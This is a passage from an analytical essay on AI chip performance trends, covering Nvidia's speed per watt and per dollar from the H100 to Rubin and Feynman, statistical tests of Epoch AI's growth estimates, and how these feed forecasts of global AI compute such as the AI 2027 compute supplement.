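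Over the long run, speed per watt has improved faster than speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power draw of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled only every 15 years, which implies that 16-bit speed per watt grew about 55% a year, compared with 41% per dollar.

Power has grown much faster since 2020. The A100's limit was 400 watts, GB200's is 1,200 and Rubin's is reportedly 2,300, so the limit has doubled every two and a half years. Part of the rise comes from the second die in the newer chips, but power per die has still doubled about every four years, far faster than the historical rate.

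The next table gives the gain in dense speed per watt at a fixed number format. The expected gains use the two-year doubling time that Rahman found for leading chips.

| Step | Years | 16-bit gain per watt | FP8 gain per watt | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 (8-bit integers on the A100) | 2.4 |
| H100 to GB200 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| GB200 to GB300 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
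| GB200 to Rubin | 1.75 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| H100 to Rubin | 3.75 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Hopper and Blackwell both beat the general trend in speed, but neither kept up with the trend in energy efficiency. They got part of their speed by using more power. The server version of the B200 is slightly more efficient than the GB200 but is also below the trend.

GB300 reduced speed per watt except in FP4, where it rose by 29%. Rubin's FP8 efficiency gain over GB200 matched the expected gain, but did not make up Blackwell's earlier shortfall. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 after nearly four years.

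Rubin's results depend on an unconfirmed power figure. At 1,800 watts, the limit Nvidia reportedly planned before raising it, Rubin's performance per watt would be 2.3 times GB200's in FP8 and 1.1 times at 16 bits. The FP8 gain would then be above trend, but the 16-bit gain would still be well below it.

The effect is easiest to see with a fixed supply. If the chips themselves could draw 100 megawatts in total, an operator could run about 143,000 H100s, 83,000 GB200s or 43,000 Rubin packages:

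| 100 megawatts of chips | H100e at 8 bits | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 143,000 | 143,000 |
| GB200 | 211,000 | 211,000 |
| Rubin, at 2,300 watts | 384,000 | 176,000 |

Whole racks use more power than their GPUs alone. Data Gravity lists 132 to 140 kilowatts for a GB300 rack and about 250 for a Rubin-class rack. On those figures, Rubin delivers about 1.9 times GB300's performance per watt of rack power in FP8 and 1.3 times in FP4. The trend implies 1.4 times for one year, so the FP4 gain is slightly below trend.

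Nvidia prefers to measure delivered output, which shows far larger gains than chip speed per watt. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that GB300 produces up to 25 times as much output per watt as Hopper on DeepSeek V4 Pro, up to 20 times on GLM 5.1 and up to 10 times on Kimi K2.6. GB300's FP8 speed per watt is only 1.3 times the H100's, and even its FP4 speed per watt is only 3.8 times the H100's FP8 figure.

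Much of the difference comes from the rack, which links 72 GPUs, compared with eight in a Hopper server. This saves electricity, but the gain comes more from how Nvidia connects the chips than from the chips themselves.

Nvidia says software updates also raised output per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in one month, more than the efficiency trend delivers in four years. Sellers have plenty of room to choose which result to report, since it ranges from 10 to 25 depending on the model and can change fivefold in a month, although Nvidia calls performance per watt "a metric that can't be gamed". Peak speed per watt at a fixed format is a narrower measure, but it is better for comparing chip generations.

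## Is a faster pace likely to last?

Recent chips beat the long-run trend on some measures and fell short of it on others. They may have beaten it only because of where the comparison starts and ends, or because of improvements that chipmakers can make only once.

### Start dates, end dates and the choice of chips

Chips improve in steps, so a measured growth rate depends on how many steps fall inside the period. If performance doubles at each launch and launches come exactly two years apart, the true rate is 41% a year. Someone who measures from just before one launch to just after the next counts two doublings in two years, or 100% a year, while someone who measures from just after a launch to just before the next counts none. Over ten years, the same two choices give 52% and 32% a year, so a longer period reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

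Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grew 49% a year covers less than three years and only one full change of generation. Refitting its quarterly averages over other periods gives very different rates:

| Period | Growth per year | Blackwell's role |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q3 2024 | 10% | Not yet on sale |
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2024 | 19% | First quarter of sales |
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 49% | Whole switch, after a long flat stretch |
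| Q3 2023 to Q4 2025 | 65% | Whole switch, after a shorter flat stretch |
| Q1 2024 to Q4 2025 | 83% | Switch fills most of the period |
| Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 122% | Almost nothing but the switch |

A fairer comparison uses two quarters at the same stage of the cycle. The H100 and H200 accounted for 63% of spending in the second quarter of 2023, and Blackwell accounted for 60% two years later. Average performance per dollar rose 2.27-fold between those quarters, or 51% a year. Counting GB300 by its 8-bit speed instead of its FP4 speed lowers the annual rate to 44%. However, the comparison covers only one change of generation, and it starts from Hopper, whose poor value at launch makes the next improvement look bigger.

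Growth rates from pairs of flagship chips vary even more. These use dense speeds for the server versions and for Rubin:

| Pair | Format | Years | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 16-bit | 1.25 | 5.9 | 313% |
| P100 to B300 | 16-bit | 9.25 | 106 | 66% |
| V100 to B300 | 16-bit | 8.0 | 18 | 44% |
| H100 to B200 | 16-bit | 2.0 | 2.3 | 51% |
| H100 to B300 | 16-bit | 2.75 | 2.3 | 35% |
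| H100 to Rubin | 16-bit | 3.75 | 4.0 | 45% |
| H100 to Rubin | FP8 | 3.75 | 8.8 | 79% |

Starting from the V100 instead of the P100 excludes the jump to tensor cores and cuts the growth rate by a third. Treating the B300 as the H100's successor, instead of the B200 released nine months earlier, lowers the growth rate between those two generations from 51% a year to 35%.

In Epoch AI's own comparison, GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. That is a gain of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the fitted rate for 2023 to 2025. The match is partly luck, because using GB300's 8-bit speed cuts the gain to about 25-fold, or 43% a year, and the P100 is again the last flagship without tensor cores.

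### Does 49% a year mean that the trend has changed?

The older price-performance trend of about 39% a year is within the new estimate's 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The two also use different metrics, FP32 speed for the older trend and spending-weighted TPP for the new estimate. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart built on Epoch AI's data, also uses FP32. The B200 is only 12% faster than the H100 in FP32, so an FP32 series would have left out most of what Blackwell's buyers paid for.

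If one sets the difference in metrics aside, a rough test is possible. Growth compounds, so the comparison should use logarithms. A 90% interval spans 2 × 1.645 standard errors, which gives

standard error = (ln 1.66 − ln 1.36) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 0.0606

The gap between the two rates is ln 1.49 − ln 1.39, or about 0.07, which is 1.15 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the older trend further weakens the evidence that the rates differ.

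The published interval is probably too narrow as well. Epoch AI calculated it by bootstrap resampling, which refits the line to many random draws from the data. If those draws treat the twelve quarters as independent, the interval understates the uncertainty. The quarterly average is on or above the fitted line in the first two quarters, below it for the next six and above it for the last four. A single step would produce this pattern, and the quarters within each stretch largely repeat one another.

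A Bayesian update combines the old trend with the new data. Take a prior centred on 39% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in logs. This prior is only an illustration. It amounts to being about two-thirds sure that the true rate lies between 32% and 46%. Each estimate gets a weight of one over its squared standard deviation, so the prior gets 1 ÷ 0.05² = 400 and the new data get 1 ÷ 0.0606² = 272. The combined log growth rate is

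(400 × 0.329 + 272 × 0.399) ÷ (400 + 272) = 0.357

and e^0.357 is 1.43, or 43% a year, with a 90% range of about 34% to 52%. At that rate performance per dollar doubles every 1.9 years, compared with 2.1 on the old trend.

The answer moves with the prior and with how far one trusts the interval:

| Prior | Result with the published interval | Result with an interval twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 39%, standard deviation 0.02 | 40% | 39% |
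| 39%, standard deviation 0.05 | 43% | 40% |
| 39%, standard deviation 0.10 | 46% | 43% |
| 33%, standard deviation 0.05 | 39% | 35% |

The last row starts from Epoch AI's 2022 estimate for all GPUs. Someone would have to be very uncertain about the old trend and very confident in the interval to end up near 49%. These numbers make a small speed-up plausible, but a large one is not well supported. However, they describe the recent past, and whether the next decade will be similar depends on where further gains can come from.

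### When do transistors stop shrinking?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models what happens to GPUs when transistors reach the size of atoms. The researchers fitted 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that two features explain nearly all the differences in speed, the number of cores and the process size (the nominal transistor size in nanometres):

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

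Doubling the number of cores multiplies speed by about 1.9, and halving the process size multiplies it by about 1.3. The number of cores doubled every 2.7 years, and process size halved every 4.8 years. Together, these changes double speed about every 2.4 years, close to the general trend.

The model then adds two limits. The first is on transistor size. Transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and the researchers put most of the probability on a limit below 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, but only down to some minimum, and the lowest figure in the data is 600,000 per core. The researchers drew both limits at random a thousand times. In the median run, top GPUs reach the size limit around 2030 and the core limit around 2033, when their speed stops rising. The range for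 this plateau is 2027 to 2035, at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FP32 operations a second.

Rubin provides a check on a forecast whose data end in 2021. Its FP32 speed, roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁴, is already above the low end of the range predicted for the ceiling, though Rubin has two dies and the forecast was for GPUs of about the same size as before. The top of the range is about eight times Rubin's speed. At the general trend, those three doublings would take seven years, until 2033. Process size gives a similar date. TSMC makes Rubin on a 3-nanometre process, and the middle of the researchers' distribution for the limit is half that, 1.5 nanometres. At the historical pace, that halving would take until about 2031.

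The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on process names. The researchers found that the names still closely track the smallest dimension of a transistor, but Dally's wire spacings shrank much less than the numbers in the names. If real dimensions are shrinking more slowly than those numbers, the hard limit is further away, but the gains before it is reached are also smaller.

Other assumptions matter more for AI. The model covers FP32 on ordinary cores and leaves out tensor cores, and Rubin's FP4 speed is almost 300 times its FP32 speed. The predicted ceiling therefore does not directly apply to how fast an AI chip can multiply matrices. But tensor cores are made of the same transistors, so they would also stop benefiting from miniaturisation. The model also assumes that miniaturisation continues at its past rate until transistors can shrink no further, that software can spread its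 work over many times more cores, and that heat imposes no separate limit. It leaves out 3D chips and alternatives such as optical computing.

Other estimates that Epoch AI cites fall in the same period. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028. A 2021 analysis estimated that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well 3D stacking works. If density doubles every two years, it would reach the 20-fold limit around 2030 and the 100-fold limit around 2034. So miniaturisation probably has room for a few more generations, but much less after the early 2030s. It can sustain the old pace for a while but is unlikely to cause a faster one.

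### Number formats below four bits

Cutting numbers from 16 bits to 4 gave users two doublings of speed. Going to 2 bits and then to 1 would give at most two more, equal to about four years of growth at the old price-performance trend. After that, using fewer bits could not increase speed any further.

Those two will be harder to use, because a 2-bit number has only four possible values. The scale factors that make very short numbers workable also take up a larger share of memory as the numbers get shorter. They bring Nvidia's FP4 format to 4.5 bits per number and would bring a 2-bit version to 2.5, so halving the length of each number from 4 bits to 2 would cut memory use only 1.8-fold.

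Two features of Rubin may indicate how Nvidia sees the next step. Its 3-bit mode saves memory but still multiplies in FP8. According to Ibarra and colleagues, its tensor cores also accept a new kind of scale factor with a wider range, which reduces rounding errors in some cases. Neither feature shortens the arithmetic below 4 bits.

A designer can also speed up one number format by removing circuits for another. SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia did this with Rubin CPX, a planned single-die inference chip, as it had with the B300. This approach has a limit too, because a chip that is mostly FP4 circuits has little left to remove, and FP4 circuits do poorly on work that needs longer numbers.

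### Rubin Ultra and larger packages

The second die supplied most of Blackwell's gain at fixed format. Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that Nvidia's roadmap at the time went from two compute dies to four with Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, which would have a terabyte of memory per package. A new rack called Kyber would link 144 of these packages, twice as many as current racks, and deliver at least four times the performance of a rack with 72 Blackwell packages.

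Doubts about the four-die Rubin Ultra appeared within weeks. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that factories were still planning for two dies. Wccftech explained that a package large enough for four dies could warp under heat and mechanical stress, leaving fewer working units. Around the start of July, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version because it was too hard to make.

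Four dies would have doubled Rubin's performance per package, according to Tom's Hardware, so cancelling the four-die design halves that planned figure. Wccftech relays a claim that total performance will not fall, because Nvidia will mount two packages on one board. Both can be true, since the board would hold the same silicon. But links between packages are usually slower than links inside one, and the buyer still pays for four dies.

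Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis report that the Kyber rack will also arrive more than a year late. The problem is a circuit board that replaces the cables between chips and switches. Trade analyses describe a board with 78 layers and an area of nearly a square metre, and doing the same job without it would take more than 20,000 cables. Nvidia had planned to join two current racks back to back as a stopgap, but reportedly dropped the idea when its largest customers objected. If this is right, the largest group of directly linked Rubin Ultra packages in 2027 will be no bigger than today's.

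Nvidia responded that its roadmap was intact but did not say whether it meant the original roadmap. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the problem was unlikely to change the chip roadmap. In November, Nvidia described the roadmap as "on track", and *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Nvidia has not confirmed the number of dies, so the product may launch on schedule with fewer of them.

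The size matters a good deal for the trend. If Rubin Ultra ships in the third quarter of 2027, two and three-quarter years after GB200, the general trend predicts a 2.3-fold gain between the two.

| Rubin Ultra package | 16-bit gain over GB200 | Ratio to trend | FP8 gain over GB200 | Ratio to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dies, each as fast as Rubin's | 1.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Four dies, each as fast as Rubin's | 3.2 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 3.1 |

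Nvidia may well make each die somewhat faster, as it did for FP4 with the B300. But a two-die Rubin Ultra would probably be a refresh like the B300, and its 16-bit speed would fall behind the trend again.

### Feynman, stacking and power

Ibarra and colleagues regard Rubin as a modest revision of Blackwell's architecture and Feynman as a new family, which will force engineers to rewrite many kernels, as they did when moving from Hopper to Blackwell. Feynman will also stack dies, which AMD has done since the MI300X. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that the company has announced a multi-rack Feynman system, the NVL1152.

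Stacking gets around the limit on the size of a single die and shortens the distances that data must travel. It does not make transistors cheaper, because the buyer pays for every layer, and it makes heat harder to remove. Two stacked dies produce about twice the heat of one over the same area unless each runs more efficiently. SemiAnalysis thought it infeasible for Rubin CPX to exceed one watt per square millimetre, but that limit does not apply to every chip. If Rubin's compute dies are as large as Blackwell's, its reported 2,300 watts come to about 1.4 watts per square millimetre of compute die, though some of this power goes to memory and other parts of the package. Better cooling can raise the limit, but it costs more.

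Much of the recent progress has already come from chips using more power. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose fourfold and the power limit 3.3-fold. Speed per watt therefore rose only about 6% a year at 16 bits and 30% a year in FP8, compared with the 40% a year that Rahman found for leading chips. A Kyber rack with 144 packages at Rubin's reported limit would need about 330 kilowatts for the packages alone, while a whole Rubin rack needs about 250. Data centres with plenty of electricity can supply the extra power for some time, but those without it get only the efficiency gains.

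### Memory and the price of progress

Even if each new process makes transistors more expensive, this has little effect on today's AI chip prices. Logic dies make up less than 15% of the B200's $6,400 production cost, or at most $960. If that cost doubled and Nvidia passed on the full increase, the price of a $37,000 chip would rise by less than 3%. The expense of new processes may still slow their arrival.

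Memory has a much larger effect. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that server makers have told large customers to expect price increases, in many cases above 15%, on Blackwell and Rubin systems shipped from early 2027. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the kind of memory these systems use, and they have not kept up with demand.

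A 15% price rise cancels about five months of growth at 39% a year. If it applies to old and new chips alike, the ratio between generations stays the same, but the average dollar buys less than a year earlier. Such declines have seldom lasted long in computing. Memory makers are adding capacity, and prices could fall as sharply as they rose. Even so, extending the 49% rate from the end of 2025 would probably overstate growth in 2026 and 2027, unless Rubin's gains are large enough to offset the higher prices.

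### Reasons to expect a lasting speed-up

Nvidia's yearly releases are the usual starting point for arguing that the pace will be faster, but they are limited evidence because not every release is a large improvement. Between Blackwell in 2024 and Feynman in 2028, Nvidia plans one large step, Rubin, and two refreshes. A yearly schedule brings each improvement to customers sooner, but growth speeds up only if chips improve more per year than they used to. The B300, one of the refreshes, added no performance at 8 or 16 bits.

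There is stronger evidence that adoption has sped up. According to Kerravala, the largest cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell. Shilov puts Rubin's first-quarter revenue at a record $20 billion, partly because the market has grown. Rubin made up 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, while Blackwell made up about a third in the quarter ending January 2025. Quicker adoption makes growth happen earlier, but it doesn't make growth faster in the long run.

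Specialised inference chips could raise growth by easing the memory limit on text generation. Groq's chips hold data in on-chip memory, which can deliver about 150 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a B200's separate memory stacks. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip holds little data and a large model needs hundreds of chips. Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for Groq's technology in December 2025, and Jon Peddie Research describes a rack of 256 Groq chips that works alongside Rubin racks. Nvidia's roadmap includes new versions in 2027 and 2028.

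These plans change quickly. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* that the Groq chips have replaced Rubin CPX, which may return with Feynman. Splitting work between specialised chips is also another one-time gain, possibly a large one like that from tensor cores, because a company that has already moved its text generation to the right kind of chip cannot do so again.

Competition is more likely to lower chip prices than to change the physical limits on chips. Google, Amazon and AMD now sell or rent serious alternatives, and Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% leaves a lot of room for price cuts. If rivals forced that margin down to 50%, with costs unchanged, prices would halve and performance per dollar would double. That gain would equal about two years of ordinary growth, and it too can happen only once. So far the margin has held, and rivals need the same scarce memory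 as Nvidia.

AI-assisted chip design is the only item on the list that could keep compounding, because better AI could design better chips. At Nvidia's 2026 developer conference, Dally said that moving the company's library of basic circuits to a new process used to take eight people about ten months. An AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU, and its designs match or beat the human ones. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to cut the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks. Cheaper design would make it worthwhile to build chips for narrower purposes.

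Faster design does not remove the other bottlenecks, however. Rubin Ultra's reported problems are a package that may warp and a circuit board that is hard to manufacture. Memory factories take years to build. Huawei's record since 2022 suggests that design alone achieves little when the manufacturing process does not improve, though its engineers did not have today's AI tools. There is no sign yet in the chips on sale that AI is speeding up materials research or factory construction. If it does, the case for acceleration will be much stronger, and past trends will be a poor guide.

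However, the recent jumps came largely from one-time changes. These include most of the factors in Dally's breakdown, the second die, and the switch from air to liquid cooling that came with higher power. Growth need not slow as a result, because engineers have kept finding new one-time changes for decades, and the long-run trend is largely made of them. But because the trend already includes such changes, a lasting speed-up requires them to come more often or be larger than before, and there is little evidence of either.

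### Tracking several kinds of chip

The variety of chip designs also makes a single trend line less useful. A Groq chip has no high-bandwidth memory, so a chart of total memory bandwidth shipped would leave it out. What counts as one operation differs between chips, and a well-tuned training run typically uses only 35–50% of a GPU's peak speed. A new architecture could double a data centre's useful output while barely changing its peak FLOP/s.

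The alternative is to track each type of chip and its constraints separately. GPUs are limited mostly by memory, power and how busy operators can keep them. On-chip-memory designs are limited by the area and cost of that memory, and Cerebras's wafer-sized chips partly by TSMC's capacity to make the connections across the wafer. When one of these constraints eases, only the forecast for that design changes.

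This takes far more work than fitting a line, and it leaves more room for wishful guesses about which design will win. GPUs and TPUs will probably still provide most AI computing in 2028, so the single trend should not be far off before then. A reasonable compromise is to keep the trend for those chips and compare all designs on delivered output, with the same model, at the same speed per user and on the same date.

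### What the next two generations could settle

Feynman will be the better test, because Rubin Ultra may be only a refresh. If Feynman ships in the third quarter of 2028, two years after Rubin, the existing trends predict these values:

| Measure | Rubin | Doubling time (years) | Predicted for Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 4,000 | 2.3 | 7,300 |
| Dense FP8 speed (TFLOP/s) | 17,500 | 2.3 | 32,000 |
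| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 19.2 | 2.7 | 32 |
| 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt, at the reported 2,300 watts | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| FP8 TFLOP/s per watt, at the reported 2,300 watts | 7.6 | 2.0 | 15 |
| FP8 TFLOP/s per dollar, at $7.8 million a rack | 0.16 | 2.1 | 0.31 |

A stacked package that reached 7,300 TFLOP/s with twice the power and at twice the price would match the first row but fall short of the trend for speed per watt and per dollar. Beating all six rows would be good evidence of a faster pace, particularly if AMD's and Google's chips did the same. If only the FP8 row were beaten, it would mean that Nvidia had again devoted more of the chip's area to low-precision number formats.

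The next useful date for price-performance is the quarter when Rubin reaches about 60% of spending, which was Blackwell's share in mid-2025. Epoch AI's average was 1.96 then. If Rubin reaches that share in mid-2027, the average should be about 3.8 on the old trend, or 4.4 if it grows 49% a year. Rubin's own figure is about 4.2 at Morgan Stanley's price of $55,000, so the average would reach 3.8 only if all other purchases averaged 3.2, well above GB300's 2.3. Cheap TPUs could make that possible, but a 15% rise in Nvidia's prices would make 3.8 harder to reach.

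Neither test can detect a small difference in growth rates. By the end of 2028, three years of growth at 49% would leave performance per dollar only 23% higher than growth at 39%, and a change in memory prices or a delayed launch could hide most of that gap. Growth at 66%, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would leave it 70% higher than growth at 39%, which would be hard to miss. Two more generations can therefore confirm or rule out a dramatic speed-up, but whether the rate is closer to 39% or 49% will probably remain unclear into the 2030s.

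## What would a lasting gap mean for forecasts of available compute?

AI forecasters cannot wait until the 2030s to choose between growth of 39% and 49% a year in performance per dollar, because the computing power available to companies limits how large a model they can train and how many copies of it they can run. The choice matters less than it might seem, because better hardware is only one source of growth in computing power, and higher spending has contributed more lately.

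### Three ways to break down the same growth

Any stock of chips costs a certain amount of money, draws a certain amount of power and contains a certain area of silicon. Its computing capacity equals any one of these inputs times the performance per unit of that input. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in capacity = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

growth in capacity = growth in power × growth in performance per watt

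growth in capacity = growth in silicon × growth in performance per unit of silicon

These equations hold by definition, so they must give the same answer for the same chips and the same period. Epoch AI's study of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 found that the leading systems' performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while their power needs and hardware costs each doubled every year. Performance per dollar and performance per watt therefore each grew by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 2, or 1.25, a year.

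Someone who mixes the equations will count the same improvement twice. Multiplying the doubling in cost by both efficiency gains gives growth of 2 × 1.25 × 1.25, or 3.1 times a year, and after five years the forecast would be three times too high. The same error can happen with chip speeds. If spending grows 68% a year and performance per dollar grows 49%, capacity grows 2.5 times a year. Multiplying again by 1.35 because each chip is faster would wrongly give 3.4, because faster chips are the main reason a dollar buys more.

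For a forecast, the useful equation is the one with the scarcest input. Suppose that money, power and silicon were all just sufficient last year, and that companies could obtain the following increases this year:

| Input | Growth in supply | Growth in performance per unit | Growth in capacity it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Power | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Silicon, with its packaging and memory | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

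Capacity then grows only 2.1 times, regardless of performance per watt. If buyers still spend 1.7 times as much, they bid up the price of scarce chips, and each dollar buys 1.2 times as much computing as before instead of 1.4 times. Performance per dollar therefore depends on supply as well as engineering.

Power takes longer to add. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Much of the power available in late 2028 therefore depends on sites that companies are starting now.

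### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, applied the silicon equation to the whole world. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of that year. It has the stock of AI computing power growing 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The growth rate is the product of two factors:

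1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) = 2.23

The 1.35 is Epoch AI's long-run trend for chip speed, a doubling every 2.3 years. That trend measures speed per chip, but the equation uses speed per unit of silicon. Dean accounted for this by dividing Rubin's expected sixfold speedup over the H100 at 16 bits by its 2.4-fold increase in silicon. The result is a 2.5-fold gain per unit of silicon over three years, which is again a factor of about 1.35 a year. Without the division, the second die would be counted twice, once as a faster chip and once as extra silicon.

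The 1.65 comes from the supply chain. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory each expanded about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. Dean expected both to double every year after that, but divided this growth by 1.2 because each new design is harder to make. Wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into dies, were not yet scarce, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC in 2023. Dean expected wafers to become the limit after 2027 and to slow production growth to a factor of about 1.25 a year. At the same rate of chip improvement, computing capacity would then grow by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

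The forecast also lists spending and power for each year, so one can check whether it agrees with itself:

| Dean's forecast, yearly growth from 2024 to 2027 | Growth in input | Growth in performance per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area produced | 1.66 | 1.39 | 2.3 |
| Data-centre spending | 1.55 | 1.39 | 2.1 |
| Power drawn by the whole stock | 1.90 | 1.22 | 2.3 |

The three products nearly match. According to the forecast, the growth requires spending of $1 trillion in 2027 and AI data centres drawing 62 gigawatts by the end of that year.

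### How the forecast compares with sales

Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 1.3 million H100 equivalents in 2023 and 5 million in 2024. Dean's figures are 2 million and 5 million. For Nvidia in 2023, the two sources are close, at 1.1 and 1.2 million. Their figures for other companies differ more, partly because Epoch AI's records for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed in 2025 as in 2024, and that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. By that estimate, the year's additions were about 13.5 million H100e, compared with Dean's figure of 11 million.

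*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) gives the most recent growth rate. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, from the equivalent of about 91,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, because companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

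The next table extends Epoch AI's figures to 2027, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year. Its totals cover chips sold since the start of 2022, including any that have failed or been retired.

| Millions of H100e | New, Dean | New, Epoch AI | Total at year end, Dean | Total at year end, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 11 | 13.5 | 18 | 20 |
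| 2026 (extended) | 25 | 34 | 40 | 54 |
| 2027 (extended) | 60 | 84 | 100 | 138 |

At this pace, the world total would pass 100 million H100e around the end of August 2027, four months earlier than Dean forecast. It would be exactly 100 million at the end of 2027 only if sales growth slowed to about a doubling each year. Dean's forecast now looks slightly cautious about the supply of chips, though many readers thought it aggressive when it came out.

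Dean seems to have underestimated production more than chip efficiency. Each Blackwell die is only 14 to 26% faster than an H100 in FP8. If the rest of the market was similar, a 2.7-fold rise in computing power required more than twice as much silicon. Dean had expected 1.6 times as much.

The choice of unit makes the forecast look even more cautious. Dean defines an H100e by Total Processing Performance, so a GB300 counts as 3.8 H100e instead of the 2.5 in Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts GB300 sales at 1.5 million by the end of 2025, so Dean's definition would add about 2 million H100e to that year's total.

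Dean expected Rubin to reach 6,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, but it reaches 4,000. Once Rubin dominates sales, counting compute at 8 bits rather than 16 will change the world total by a factor of about two.

The 2.5-fold rate is an average, and sales grow unevenly. They jump when a new generation arrives and can stall just before. Nvidia's sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 681,000 in the fourth, as the first B200s shipped. Two flat quarters for the whole market would leave sales 37% below the trend line even if the long-run rate had not changed.

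The stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, faster than sales, because it started from a small base and the period includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow towards that rate.

Available compute after 2027 depends largely on TSMC. In January 2026 the company forecast that its AI revenue would grow by a mid-to-high fifties percentage each year until 2030. Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to update the figure in July but said that the growth rate was getting stronger. If revenue grows by 57% a year, multiplying 1.57 by Dean's 1.35 gives capacity growth of 2.1 times a year. That is probably a little high, because newer processes cost more per wafer, so revenue will rise faster than silicon area. It is still well above the 1.7 implied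 by Dean's wafer limit.

TSMC has reason to be careful with such forecasts because it pays for the factories. Wei said the company assumes demand will be lower than its customers' combined requests, because "all the truths together is not a truth". It has still added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, enough for four more factories.

### What ten percentage points are worth

Suppose that AI companies spend the same amount every year. The difference between the two rates of performance per dollar then compounds to

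(1.49 ÷ 1.39)⁵ = 1.41 and (1.49 ÷ 1.39)¹⁰ = 2.0

After five years, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing on the faster path as on the slower one, and after ten years twice as much. The total computing bought over the first five years is only 1.25 times as much, because most of the chips date from years when the two paths were still close together.

Converting the ratio into time makes it easier to compare with other parts of a forecast:

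time gained = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in total compute)

When total compute grows 2.5 times a year, a ratio of 1.41 equals about four and a half months of growth. If the current 2.5 already includes 49% annual growth in performance per dollar, a fall in that growth to 39% would lower the total to 2.33 times a year. Compute would then reach the level originally forecast for year five about five months late.

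| Growth in performance per dollar | Ratio to 39% after five years | Ratio after ten years | Value of the five-year ratio, at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 months |
| 66% | 2.4 | 5.9 | 12 months |
| 100% | 6.2 | 38 | 24 months |

The 66% row uses the top of Epoch AI's interval, and the last row assumes that performance per dollar doubles every year. A sixfold difference after five years would change almost any forecast, but growth of 49% would not, and it may not last.

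Other uncertainties are larger than the gap between 39% and 49% annual growth. Dean's forecast for 2025 missed the growth in new capacity by a factor of 1.2 in a single year, and the gap would take three years to produce an error that large. Counting Rubin at 8 bits instead of 16 changes its value by more than the gap would in ten years.

### When spending slows down

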